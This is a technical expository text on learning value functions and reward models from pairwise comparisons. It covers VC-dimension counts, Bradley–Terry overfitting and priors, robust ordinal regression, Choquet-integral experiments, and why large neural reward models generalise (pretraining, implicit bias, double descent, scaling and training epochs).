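A class of functions can fit many labellings of sets that are larger than its VC dimension. For linear value functions, Thomas Cover worked out exactly how many in 1965. Take n comparisons with d features, and suppose the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings that some set of weights can reproduce is

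2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)].

For three comparisons and two features, this gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, the same count as in the flat example.

The formula follows from adding the comparisons one at a time. Each labelling of the first n comparisons extends to at least one labelling of n + 1. It extends to two if some weights that reproduce it also give the two new options equal scores, because a slight change to those weights can then favour either option. Weights that tie the new pair have one fewer degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend both ways is the count for n comparisons and d − 1 features. Adding this to the count for n comparisons and d features gives the count for n + 1 comparisons.

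Dividing by 2^n gives the chance that a linear function can fit n random labels perfectly. With 20 features, the chances are as follows.

| Comparisons | Chance of a perfect fit to random labels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 60 | 0.4% |

If someone answers 40 comparisons by tossing a coin, there is an even chance that a weighted sum of 20 features can reproduce every answer. Its accuracy on further coin tosses will still be 50%. With 60 comparisons a perfect fit is very unlikely, but the weighted sum can reproduce at least 40 answers on average, by fitting 20 exactly and getting half of the other 40 right by chance.

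A function can fit a careful person's occasional slips in the same way, by distorting its weights. Suppose the flat hunter also scores brightness, and the flats in each of the three earlier pairs were equally bright. The hunter then misreads a listing and picks a flat that is two points worse for size, one point worse for closeness and 0.1 points brighter. If the weights on size and closeness are 1 and 1.5, the function needs a weight above 35 on brightness to reproduce this choice. A one-point difference in brightness then outweighs any possible difference in size.

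A penalty on large weights discourages this. The learner minimises

training loss + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keep the weights on size and closeness fixed for simplicity, and use the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the comparisons. With λ = 0.1, the best weight on brightness is about 0.5. The function then gets the misread comparison wrong, which is the right outcome. Without the penalty there is no best weight, because every increase in the weight on brightness lowers the loss a little further.

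Another comparison could also reveal the mistake. If the hunter later gives up a point of brightness for a point of size, no weights can reproduce all five answers, so the learner has to treat at least one as an error.

### Scores that grow without limit

The Bradley–Terry model can produce extreme scores even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, and give the three items scores of t, 0 and −t. The likelihood of the results is

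σ(t) × σ(t) × σ(2t),

which is 0.47 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 5. It keeps rising as t grows, so no finite scores maximise it.

A single item that never loses causes the same problem, even if the other results are mixed. Suppose X beats Y in nine of ten comparisons, and Z beats Y in its only comparison. The best estimate puts X about 2.2 points above Y, since σ(2.2) is 90%. But the likelihood keeps rising as Z's score increases, so the fitted model ranks Z above X because of a single win.

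Lester Ford gave the condition for a finite solution in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other group. The results for A, B and C fail this test because neither B nor C has beaten A. If C beats A in one further comparison, the results pass, and the best scores are then 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

Sparse datasets often fail Ford's test. If 100 equally good items take part in five comparisons each, about three of them will win all five by chance, and one such item is enough to fail the test. The weights of a linear value function also grow without limit if they can reproduce every comparison. By Cover's theorem, this happens half the time with 20 features and 40 randomly labelled comparisons.

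A prior keeps the scores finite. If the analyst assumes that the scores come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, the most probable scores are those that minimise

training loss + Σ f(x)² / (2v).

This is the squared penalty again, applied to scores instead of weights. The table shows its effect on the original three results.

| Method | A's score | Chance that A beats B | Chance that A beats C |
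|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | No finite value | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| Prior with variance 100 | 3.39 | 97% | 99.9% |
| Prior with variance 1 | 0.59 | 64% | 77% |

Three results are too few to tell whether A would beat B 64% or 97% of the time, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. With enough data, the analyst can choose the prior variance that best predicts held-out comparisons. A simpler remedy is to give every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a dummy item with a score of zero, which always satisfies Ford's condition.

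The items rank in the same order in every row of the table, so the choice of prior doesn't affect pairwise accuracy here, but it does affect log loss. If C beats A in a new comparison, the loss is 1.4 with a prior variance of 1 and 6.8 with a prior variance of 100. The problem in this case is overconfidence, and dividing all the scores by a constant would correct it.

With a prior variance of 1, X scores 0.68, Z scores 0.24 and Y scores −0.92, so X now ranks above Z. The prior lowers Z's score more than X's because there is less evidence for Z's. Dividing all the scores by the same positive constant would not have changed the order.

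### Many functions that fit equally well

A person can answer without any mistakes and still leave the value function undetermined, as the flat hunter did. Doumpos and Zopounidis (2014), in *The Robustness Concern in Preference Disaggregation Approaches for Decision Aiding*, set out the linear program that UTA uses when a person has ranked several options. Each ranked option xᵢ gets an error eᵢ of zero or more, and the program minimises the total error subject to

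f(xᵢ) + eᵢ ≥ f(xᵢ₊₁) + eᵢ₊₁ + a small positive amount

for each option and the one ranked just below it. If the minimum is zero, every value function that satisfies the constraints is a solution.

Doumpos and Zopounidis illustrate the problem with six options that a person has sorted into two categories.

| Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | Better |
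| 4 | 5 | 8 | Better |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | Better |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Worse |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Worse |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Worse |

A weighted sum is compatible with this sorting if every option in the better category scores higher than every option in the worse one. Among compatible sums whose weights add up to 1, the weight on criterion 1 can be anywhere from zero to almost 1. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 sort the original six options correctly, and so do weights of 0, 0.65 and 0.35, but the two sets give very different scores to a new option with values of 9, 2 and 2. Under the first set it scores 8.3, well above the 4.25 of the lowest option in the better category. Under the second it scores 2.0, below two of the three options in the worse category.

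The traditional response in UTA is to find the functions that give each criterion its largest and smallest possible weight, then average them. But some of these extremes occur at more than one set of weights, so the average depends on which set the software returns. In the example, Doumpos and Zopounidis show that the average weight on criterion 1 can be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.54.

A penalty can also select a single function. One standard rule chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training comparison a margin of at least 1. For the original three comparisons of flats, this rule gives weights of 1.25 for size and 2 for closeness, a ratio of 1.6. This ratio ranks the flat (10, 3) narrowly ahead of (5, 6). The midpoint of the admissible range, 5/3, would score them equally, so the ranking depends on which rule the analyst picks.

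### Robust ordinal regression

Robust ordinal regression uses all the value functions compatible with a person's answers instead of choosing one. An option x is necessarily preferred to y if every such function scores x at least as high as y, and possibly preferred if at least one does. The analyst can test for necessary preference without listing the functions, by using a linear program to find the smallest value of f(x) − f(y) over them. The preference is necessary if that value is zero or more.

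The main objection is that the method may yield few conclusions. Before the person answers any questions, the only necessary preferences are those in which one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion. With ten unrelated criteria, this is true of about one pair in 500. Each answer rules out some value functions, but many remain if the class is flexible.

*Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an expert answers eight comparisons between hypothetical suppliers of car parts. There are ten suppliers, described by ten criteria that include quality management and pollution. The answers and their logical consequences, such as a₄ beating a₉ because a₄ beats a₇ and a₇ beats a₉, determine the order of 13 of the 45 pairs. The paper presents four value functions that reproduce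 all eight answers, but for eight of the other pairs, two of the functions give opposite orders. Robust ordinal regression could therefore order at most 37 of the 45 pairs, and probably fewer, since many other functions also fit the answers.

Some of the undecided pairs affect which supplier ranks first. Supplier a₂ does not appear in any of the eight comparisons, yet three of the functions rank it first and the fourth ranks it third, behind a₅ and a₁. A buyer who saw only one of the three rankings with a₂ first would not know that its position depended on the choice of function.

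Defenders of robust ordinal regression can reply that the analyst can use an undecided pair to choose the next question. If the expert compares a₂ with a₅, the answer eliminates at least one of the four functions. This works well when the expert is available and willing to answer more questions, but it is less useful when the decision is due today or the examples are records of past choices.

A "necessary" preference can still be wrong, because robust ordinal regression deals with ambiguity but does not by itself deal with noise. Suppose the flat hunter's real weight on closeness is 1.2, and the third of the original answers, which required a weight above 4/3, was a slip. The method will then classify (2, 8) as necessarily preferred to (7, 4), since (2, 8) scores higher at every weight above 1.25, although the hunter actually prefers (7, 4). A necessary preference can also be wrong if the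 person's real value function is outside the chosen class.

### Restricting the class

The main way to reduce both overfitting and ambiguity is to rule out some functions before looking at the answers. Analysts can do this by penalising large weights, requiring better scores to count in an option's favour, limiting interactions between criteria, or using fewer criteria.

A penalty on squared weights shrinks all of them but rarely makes any exactly zero, whereas a penalty on their absolute values often sets many to zero and so also selects criteria. In either case, the analyst usually tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validated error. The analyst can choose the number of segments in an additive value function, or the size of the groups of criteria that can interact, in the same way. With eight or ten comparisons, however, cross-validation is unreliable, and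 the analyst has to rely more on prior knowledge.

Monotonicity is often the safest piece of prior knowledge. If everyone agrees that a shorter journey to work is better, the weight on closeness cannot be negative. Requiring all 20 weights in a linear function to be positive lowers its VC dimension only from 20 to 19, because the VC dimension depends on the set of comparisons that is easiest to fit. The effect on typical comparisons is much larger. Suppose the differences are random, and reversing the sign of any one criterion's differences leaves their distribution unchanged. Requiring a weight to be positive then acts like adding one more comparison with a random label. With all 20 requirements, the chance of fitting 20 random labels falls from 100% to 50%, and the chance of fitting 40 falls from 50% to 0.4%.

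Monotonicity restricts the Choquet integral much less. With eight criteria, the integral has 255 Möbius weights. Allowing only pairwise interactions reduces this to 36, and allowing no interactions reduces it to eight.

### Experiments with the Choquet integral

The most direct evidence on limiting interactions comes from Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monotone Nonlinear Models using the Choquet Integral*. They replaced the weighted sum in logistic regression with a Choquet integral C(x), so that

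P(x is acceptable) = σ(γ(C(x) − β)).

Here β is the value above which acceptance is more likely than rejection, and γ determines how sharply the probability changes around it. The model classifies single options instead of comparing pairs, but it learns a value function in the same way. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute values of the Möbius weights and chose the maximum size of interacting groups by cross-validation within the training data.

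They tested the model on nine datasets, each with 120 to 1,728 examples and four to eight criteria. The tasks included judging job applicants, lecturers and cars, and predicting house prices and breast cancer recurrence. They trained on 20%, 50% or 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the error rates on three of the datasets for ordinary logistic regression, the Choquet model with no limit on interactions, and the model with a cross-validated limit.

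| Dataset | Share used for training | Logistic regression | Choquet, no limit | Choquet, tuned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (120) | 20% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| House prices (120) | 80% | 16.2% | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| Breast cancer (286) | 20% | 28.9% | 33.4% | 27.8% |
| Breast cancer (286) | 80% | 27.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Cars (1,728) | 20% | 14.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Cars (1,728) | 80% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

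With 20% of the house data, the unrestricted model has 255 weights and only 24 training examples, and limiting the interactions cuts its error by about six percentage points. On the breast cancer data, the unrestricted model trained on the smallest sample is wrong 33.4% of the time, which is worse than predicting no recurrence for every patient. That prediction would be wrong about 29.5% of the time, based on a slightly smaller version of the dataset in which 82 of 278 patients had a recurrence.

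Fallah Tehrani and colleagues say that logistic regression does better than their model when training data are scarce. Their results support this only for the unrestricted version, which does worse than logistic regression on five of the nine datasets at the smallest training size. The version whose flexibility is tuned by cross-validation does better than logistic regression on eight of the nine at that size, and on all nine at the larger sizes. Tuning therefore largely removes the advantage of a simple model on small samples.

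Fallah Tehrani and colleagues also compared the tuned model with two kernel versions of logistic regression, an ensemble of monotone rules, and trees with a logistic regression at each leaf. With 80% of the data used for training, the tuned model had a lower error than each of these four on seven or eight of the nine datasets. Seven wins out of nine is the minimum for significance at the 10% level in a sign test, so the evidence is moderate. They also chose the strength of the penalty "in the most favorable way" for each dataset. If they chose it by test error, their model had an advantage over ordinary logistic regression, which had nothing to tune.

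A further experiment shows that a model's ability to fit the training data is a poor guide to how flexible it should be. For each dataset, Fallah Tehrani and colleagues estimated, without using the labels, how large the interacting groups had to be for the restricted model to approximately reproduce anything the full model could produce on the training examples. On the house data, this estimate typically allowed groups of four, and the error at the smallest training size was 22.9%, hardly better than with no limit. Choosing the group size by cross-validation, which uses the labels, reduced the error to 17.1%.

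### Penalties and pairwise interactions

An additive value function can represent some interactions without the full Choquet integral. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (Liu, Kadziński and colleagues, 2019) adds a bonus or a deduction for certain pairs of criteria, and lets each criterion interact with at most one other. For example, a computer with many processor cores usually also has a fast processor, so counting both advantages in full may overstate its value. A squared penalty keeps the curves and interactions smooth, and cross-validation sets the penalty's strength.

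Liu and colleagues compared this method with UTADIS, a version of UTA for sorting options into categories, on the same nine datasets. On the house data, UTADIS had an accuracy of 82.5%. The new method reached 83.6% without interactions and 87.5% with them, and a Choquet model fitted in the same framework reached 85.3%. On the breast cancer data, UTADIS reached 71.1%, the new method 74.7% without interactions and 75.5% with them, and the Choquet model 72.9%. UTADIS did little better there than predicting no recurrence for everyone, which would have scored 70.5%.

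These comparisons probably make the new method look somewhat better than it is. Liu and colleagues tried several versions of it and reported the most accurate one for each dataset, which amounts to selecting on the test results. The method also differs from UTADIS in more than the penalty, so the penalty's separate contribution is unclear. Comparing the versions with and without interactions is more informative, because they are otherwise the same.

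### Selecting criteria

People with ten criteria in front of them may attend to only three or four. If the analyst can find out which, the value function needs fewer parameters. Zhou and colleagues look for the simplest value function that reproduces all the answers, where simplicity means minimising

p × φ + number of criteria used.

The quantity φ measures how far the criteria's curves are from straight lines, and the analyst chooses p. In the supplier example, each curve has five segments, and the solution changes with p as follows.

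| p | Criteria used | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Green image, pollution | 0.071 |
| 20 to 180 | Green innovation, green image, pollution | 0.005 |
| 200 or more | Green image, quality management, life-cycle cost, pollution | 0 |

A third criterion adds 1 to the total but lowers it by 0.066p by making the curves straighter, so it is worth including once p exceeds about 15. At p = 200, adding a fourth criterion allows all the curves to be straight lines. A model with two criteria and bent curves and a model with four criteria and straight lines are therefore both simple, in different senses, and they rank the suppliers differently.

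Zhou and colleagues then list all 17 minimal sets of criteria, meaning sets that can reproduce the eight answers but cannot do so if any criterion is removed. They infer that the expert probably considered pollution, which appears in 13 of the sets, and that green image, which appears in only three, is less likely to have mattered. But green image is in every solution in the table, and the three sets that include it are the only ones with just two criteria, so preferring simple sets leads to the opposite conclusion about it.

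Eight comparisons are too few to resolve this. An additive function with two criteria and five segments on each has a VC dimension of 9, so it can fit some sets of eight comparisons whatever the answers are. The expert's answers contain some information, since only three of the 45 possible pairs of criteria can reproduce them. But a search through many sets of criteria is likely to find some that fit by chance. The example is hypothetical and has no held-out comparisons, so it does not show whether selecting criteria improves prediction.

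When the answers contradict each other, Zhou and colleagues multiply the fitting errors by a constant and add them to the quantity they minimise. A small constant produces a simple function that ignores some answers and, in the extreme case, uses only one criterion. They suggest showing the person the results for several constants and letting them choose. This suits decision aiding, where the person's acceptance is part of the goal, but it does not stop the person from choosing a function that repeats their own mistakes.

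### When the model is too rigid

A restriction that stops a model from fitting noise can also stop it from fitting the true preferences. In the car data in the earlier table, logistic regression has an error rate of 14.1% after training on about 350 cars and 13.3% after training on about 1,400, so four times as much data barely helps. The labels come from a hierarchy of rules in which price, comfort and safety interact, which the weighted sum in logistic regression cannot represent. The Choquet model can represent much more of this hierarchy, and its error falls to 2.7%. The trees have a still lower error of 0.9%, which suggests that even the Choquet model is slightly too rigid for these data.

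A model can have a high error rate even when it is flexible enough. In another of the nine datasets, a decision maker judged 1,000 job applicants described by four features. When trained on 80% of the data, all six methods had error rates of 28% to 30%. Since the flexible methods did no better than logistic regression, the errors probably come from inconsistent judgements or from reasons that the four features do not record. A better class of functions would not reduce either kind of error much.

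The right amount of flexibility also varies between similar problems. Liu and colleagues predicted the official grades of Polish research units from four criteria. For 282 units in the humanities and social sciences, one version of their method without interactions was 84.0% accurate with straight lines, 95.6% with two segments per criterion and 82.4% with three. For 218 units in the life sciences, the same version was most accurate with straight lines, at 91.4%, and fell to 84.2% with three segments.

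Even monotonicity can be the wrong restriction. Someone may prefer a larger flat only up to a point, beyond which the cleaning and heating bills outweigh the extra space. A value function that must rise with size will misjudge the largest flats however many comparisons it is fitted to. If the errors on held-out comparisons mostly involve the largest flats, the analyst should drop the restriction for size and keep it for the other criteria.

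## Why large neural reward models can generalise despite their capacity

In 2020, OpenAI trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, or roughly 100,000 parameters per comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was nevertheless approaching that of a single human judge.

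Bounds that count parameters cannot explain why large neural reward models generalise. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, put the capacity of an ordinary neural network at roughly its number of weights. Vapnik's bound gives no information once the VC dimension exceeds the number of comparisons.

The "no free lunch" theorem extends the earlier coin-toss argument about classes of infinite VC dimension. With a million possible pairs, for any algorithm trained on 64,000 comparisons there is a distribution on which its expected error is at least 46.8%, even though some function would make no errors there. A reward model that does much better must have been trained in a way that happens to suit real preferences. The main candidate explanations are the features it inherits from pretraining, the tendency of training to find some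 of the functions that fit the data perfectly rather than others, and limits on the size of the weights.

### Pretrained features

A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned to predict text. For each prompt x and response y, the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y). A linear head u then turns the list into a score:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

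Sun and Shen show why the features matter by contrasting reward modelling with a public ranking of chatbots. The ranking has about 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons, so the reward model has to infer a response's score from features it shares with other responses.

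Pretraining can make generalisation much easier. If the hidden representation already separates relevant answers from irrelevant ones, the reward model only has to learn from the comparisons how much people care about relevance. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) kept an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fixed and trained only a small network on its representations. With 1,000 comparisons, the small network selected responses about as good as those selected by a fully fine-tuned reward model.

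Even with frozen features, a reward model can have too much capacity for the usual bounds to be useful. The representation in that Llama model has 4,096 entries, so a linear head on it has a VC dimension of up to 4,096 and can generally reproduce any labelling of 1,000 comparisons. Even with 64,000 comparisons, Vapnik's formula allows a gap of 53 percentage points between training error and true error. With good features, a perfect fit can predict well, but many other perfect fits would predict badly.

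### Which perfect fit training finds

When a linear head can reproduce every training comparison, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss makes its weights grow without limit. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights still slowly approaches the one with the largest margin, which makes the smallest score difference in the training data as large as possible for weights of a given length.

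For the flat hunter's three comparisons, gradient descent approaches a ratio of 1.6 between the weights on closeness and size, the same ratio that the explicit smallest-weights rule produced. The training algorithm has an implicit bias towards this solution, even without an added rule or penalty.

A large margin can also make the number of features irrelevant, because the earlier bound on Rademacher complexity depends on the length of the weight vector instead. Suppose no difference between two representations is longer than 1, and a weight vector of length 1 separates every training pair by at least 0.1. Scaling that vector to length 10 gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and with 64,000 comparisons the complexity is at most 0.04.

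Noise in preference labels weakens this explanation. If two pairs have almost the same representations but opposite labels, only very large weights can fit both, which makes the bound useless.

There is direct evidence that the choice among perfect fits matters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The trained model π and the original model π_ref together define an implicit reward,

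r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where β is a fixed constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare this reward with an explicit one from a linear head. The two can start from the same language model and use the same comparisons and the same loss.

Their theorem covers a simple case with frozen representations and responses of a single token, the unit of text a language model produces. Both reward models eventually reproduce every training comparison. But the implicit model stores separate weights for each token, and training on a comparison changes only the weights of the two tokens compared. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep the same difference in log-probability, so their implicit rewards stay tied and accuracy on such pairs is 50%. The explicit model uses one set of weights for all tokens, and these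 weights approach the largest-margin direction, so it can rank new tokens correctly if their representations are informative.

Razin and colleagues found a more extreme result in an experiment with longer responses and no frozen parameters. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were 100% accurate on the original wording, including for new statements. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Training had raised the probability the implicit models gave to one wording of agreement, partly by lowering the probability of other wordings.

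### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, test error falls as a model becomes more flexible, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls a second time.

Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose we use least squares to fit 100 training examples whose features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and whose answers include noise of variance 1. If several solutions fit perfectly, we choose the one with the smallest weights. The noise then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error on new examples.

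| Features | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With close to 100 features, there are few solutions to choose from, and fitting the noise takes large weights. With 1,000 features, many small weights can fit the noise instead. This does not guarantee good predictions, because the real pattern may also be spread thinly across the features. If all 1,000 features matter equally, the smallest-weight solution misses 90% of the variation it is meant to predict.

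Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression. Roughly, a few strong features must capture the real pattern, while very many weak ones absorb the noise.

Suppose the flat hunter's value function also has a feature for each listing's reference number. The hunter once mistakenly chose a flat that was two points worse for size and one point worse for closeness than the alternative. With weights of 1 on size and 1.5 on closeness, the function scores the chosen flat 3.5 points below the other. Adding 1.8 for the chosen flat's reference number and subtracting 1.8 for the other's fits the mistake. If many other comparisons hold the weights on size and closeness in place, predictions about new flats do not change, because no new flat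 has either number. Fitting the mistake with a large weight on brightness would distort those predictions, because every new flat has some brightness.

Fitting noisy training labels perfectly often reduces accuracy only moderately. Suppose a function predicts each new comparison by copying the label of the most similar training comparison. If 25% of training and test labels are wrong, independently of each other, the function's measured accuracy is 62.5% even with unlimited data, compared with 75% for a perfect function.

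Researchers have demonstrated double descent and benign overfitting in regression and classification, but apparently no one has published a demonstration of either on preference data. Some of the theory should carry over, since learning a linear value function is a classification problem on difference vectors. Researchers would still need to check whether real difference vectors have the mix of strong and weak features that the theory requires.

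A synthetic experiment gives some evidence against a second descent. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 simulated comparisons. Performance improved with size at first, stayed near its best over a broad range, and then got worse. They report no second improvement, even though the largest networks had over 1,000 parameters for each comparison. All the networks had ten inputs and no pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to reward models built on language models.

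### A guarantee for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret for reward models that are deep networks. Regret is the average true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned function scores highest instead of the best one. It can be low even when the model gets many pairwise comparisons wrong, provided that those mistakes involve nearly equal responses or responses that would never be chosen.

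The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, and the data contain enough comparisons to link them all.
- Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one, and the true reward is bounded.
- The true reward changes smoothly with its d inputs, to a degree measured by a number s.
- The network is fully connected, has a prescribed width and depth, and achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training comparisons.

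A margin condition then limits how often the best response is hard to identify. For each alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with a probability of 1/2 + t or less must be at most

c × t^(α/(1 − α)).

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value means clearer preferences. With c = 1 and t = 0.1, for example, at most 10% of prompts can be this close if α = 0.5, and at most 0.01% if α = 0.8.

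Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the required confidence, the regret after n comparisons is then at most a constant times

n^(−s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2α))).

The proof first bounds E, the average squared error in the learned scores, summed over the possible responses to a prompt. It then shows that regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)). Clear preferences help because a small scoring error cannot change the choice when the best response scores far above the others.

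The margin condition improves the rate only when α is above 1/2, which is a smaller benefit than the formula implies. Luo and colleagues give an exponent of 1/3 without the condition, but a simple argument gives 1/2. The function chooses the wrong response only if its errors on the two responses add up to at least the true gap between them, so the regret is at most √(2E).

The rate is also slow. With ten inputs, s = 2 and α = 1/2, halving the bound takes 16,384 times as many comparisons. This factor falls towards 128 as α approaches 1. If the inputs were the 4,096 numbers in a Llama representation, the factor would be more than 10^600 even with α close to 1.

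Practitioners cannot get usable numbers from the theorem's constants. For ten inputs, s = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem prescribes a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep, while Luo and colleagues' experiments used networks at most 4,096 units wide and 13 layers deep. The regret in their synthetic problem can never exceed 4, but with α = 1/2, the factors that the theorem specifies multiply to about 5,000, and a further constant has no stated value.

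Language models also have far more possible responses than the theorem can handle. Its bound depends on a measure of how well the comparisons link the responses, and the bound gets worse as this measure shrinks. If every pair of k responses is compared equally often, the measure is 2/(k − 1), which falls from 2 for two responses to 0.002 for 1,000.

The theorem is more useful as a qualitative account. A network must be large enough to represent the true reward, but if it is too large for the data, it has more room to fit noise. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with ones whose outcomes were nearly random, and regret rose with the share replaced. But the theorem assumes an untrained network, so it leaves out pretraining, which is probably the main reason large reward models need so few comparisons.

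### Model size and number of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. The gains cannot continue indefinitely, because label noise limits accuracy.

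A theory based on capacity alone would predict the opposite effect of size, because the larger models had more parameters to fit the same comparisons. The result also differs from the synthetic experiment, in which very large networks did worse. Pretraining is a plausible reason for the difference, because a larger pretrained language model starts with better features, which enlarging an untrained network does not provide.

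*FLOORA* (2026), which trains language models for architectural design, also reports that the final accuracy of its reward models rises with their size. Most of the improvement comes within the first few thousand training steps.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested scaling with far more data. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured log loss on other test sets, so their results reflect both scale and a change in data.

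| Type of test | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Spotting deliberately flawed or irrelevant answers | Loss falls as a power law at every model size |
| Recognising correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar subjects | Loss falls on more of the tests for larger models, with little or no gain for smaller ones |
| Predicting subjective preferences | No clear trend |

Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the third result partly to style. Style had less effect on their models' scores as the models grew, while some of the subjective test labels favoured longer or richer answers. If so, the larger models may have learned more about quality without predicting those labels any better.

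After further training on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human comparisons, the same models were also more accurate than ordinary language models given the same training, by more than 5% on many subtasks and by more than 10% on some when comparisons were scarce. This supports the view that earlier training reduces how much a model must learn from the final comparisons.

The number of comparisons alone is a poor measure of a dataset. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, with 270,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Using only part of either dataset made the models worse, while combining the two made them better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), however, a reward model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets did no better than one trained on a curated mixture. Adding comparisons helps if they contain new and reliable information, but large public collections may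 add duplicates, noise and conflicting standards instead.

### Training for more than one epoch

Training for a single epoch (one pass through the training data) avoids part of the capacity problem. The model predicts each comparison before learning from it, so each prediction is in effect a test on new data.

Suppose the n comparisons are independent and arrive in random order. With 95% confidence, the average true error of the successive versions of the model is at most

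√(ln 20 / (2n))

above the share of comparisons that they got wrong at first sight. For 64,000 comparisons this is 0.5 percentage points, whatever the model's capacity. The result concerns the average over the whole training run rather than the final version, and it does not explain why the errors are few. But it does show that a model with billions of parameters can have a tight error guarantee.

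A second epoch removes this protection, since the model has already trained on every comparison. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a collapse in reward-model performance during a second epoch and attributes it to memorisation. Cohere instead trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones.

Other teams have found that training for more than one epoch can help. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. Two epochs gave better accuracy than three on MultiPref's test comparisons, but three gave better results on RewardBench. The paper suggests that the third epoch helped the model detect off-topic answers, which RewardBench tests, but made it overfit other patterns in MultiPref. Malik and colleagues call one epoch common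 practice, but they also tried two and three because several recent projects had strong results with more than one.

These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the amount of training in an epoch varies. A second pass through a small dataset may involve fewer updates than a single pass through a large one, and the size of each update depends on the learning rate. In Cohere's first stage, the learning rate peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the rate that Wang, Lin and colleagues used, so each comparison may have changed the model more. Held-out accuracy is therefore a better guide to when training should stop than a fixed number of epochs.

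*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends training reward models for only one epoch. It treats a validation accuracy of 68–75% as good and warns that higher figures often mean the model has overfitted "annotation artifacts". Overfitting to quirks of individual training comparisons would lower validation accuracy, so a higher score is suspicious only if the validation labels share the same artefacts, such as a preference for long answers. The right range also depends on the task. Razin and colleagues' reward models reached 97% on held-out mathematics problems, where only one of the two answers is correct.

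### Fine-tuned, frozen and implicit reward models

To build a reward model, a developer can fine-tune the whole network along with a linear head, train only a small head on frozen features, or use the implicit reward from DPO. Razin and colleagues compared the first and third options, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training runs for each. Tao and colleagues compared the first two with an 8-billion-parameter model. They had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses and scored the choices with a separate, stronger reward model, but did not report pairwise accuracy.

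| Measure | Full fine-tuning | Frozen features, small network | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, general chat | 75.2% | – | 64.6% |
| Held-out accuracy, mathematics | 97.1% | – | 97.2% |
| Score of choices on HH-RLHF, 1,000 comparisons | 1.49 | 1.43 | – |
| The same, with 8 times the data | 1.93 | 1.73 | – |
| Score of choices on Reddit summaries, 1,000 comparisons | 0.69 | 0.78 | – |
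| The same, with 8 times the data | 1.23 | 1.11 | – |

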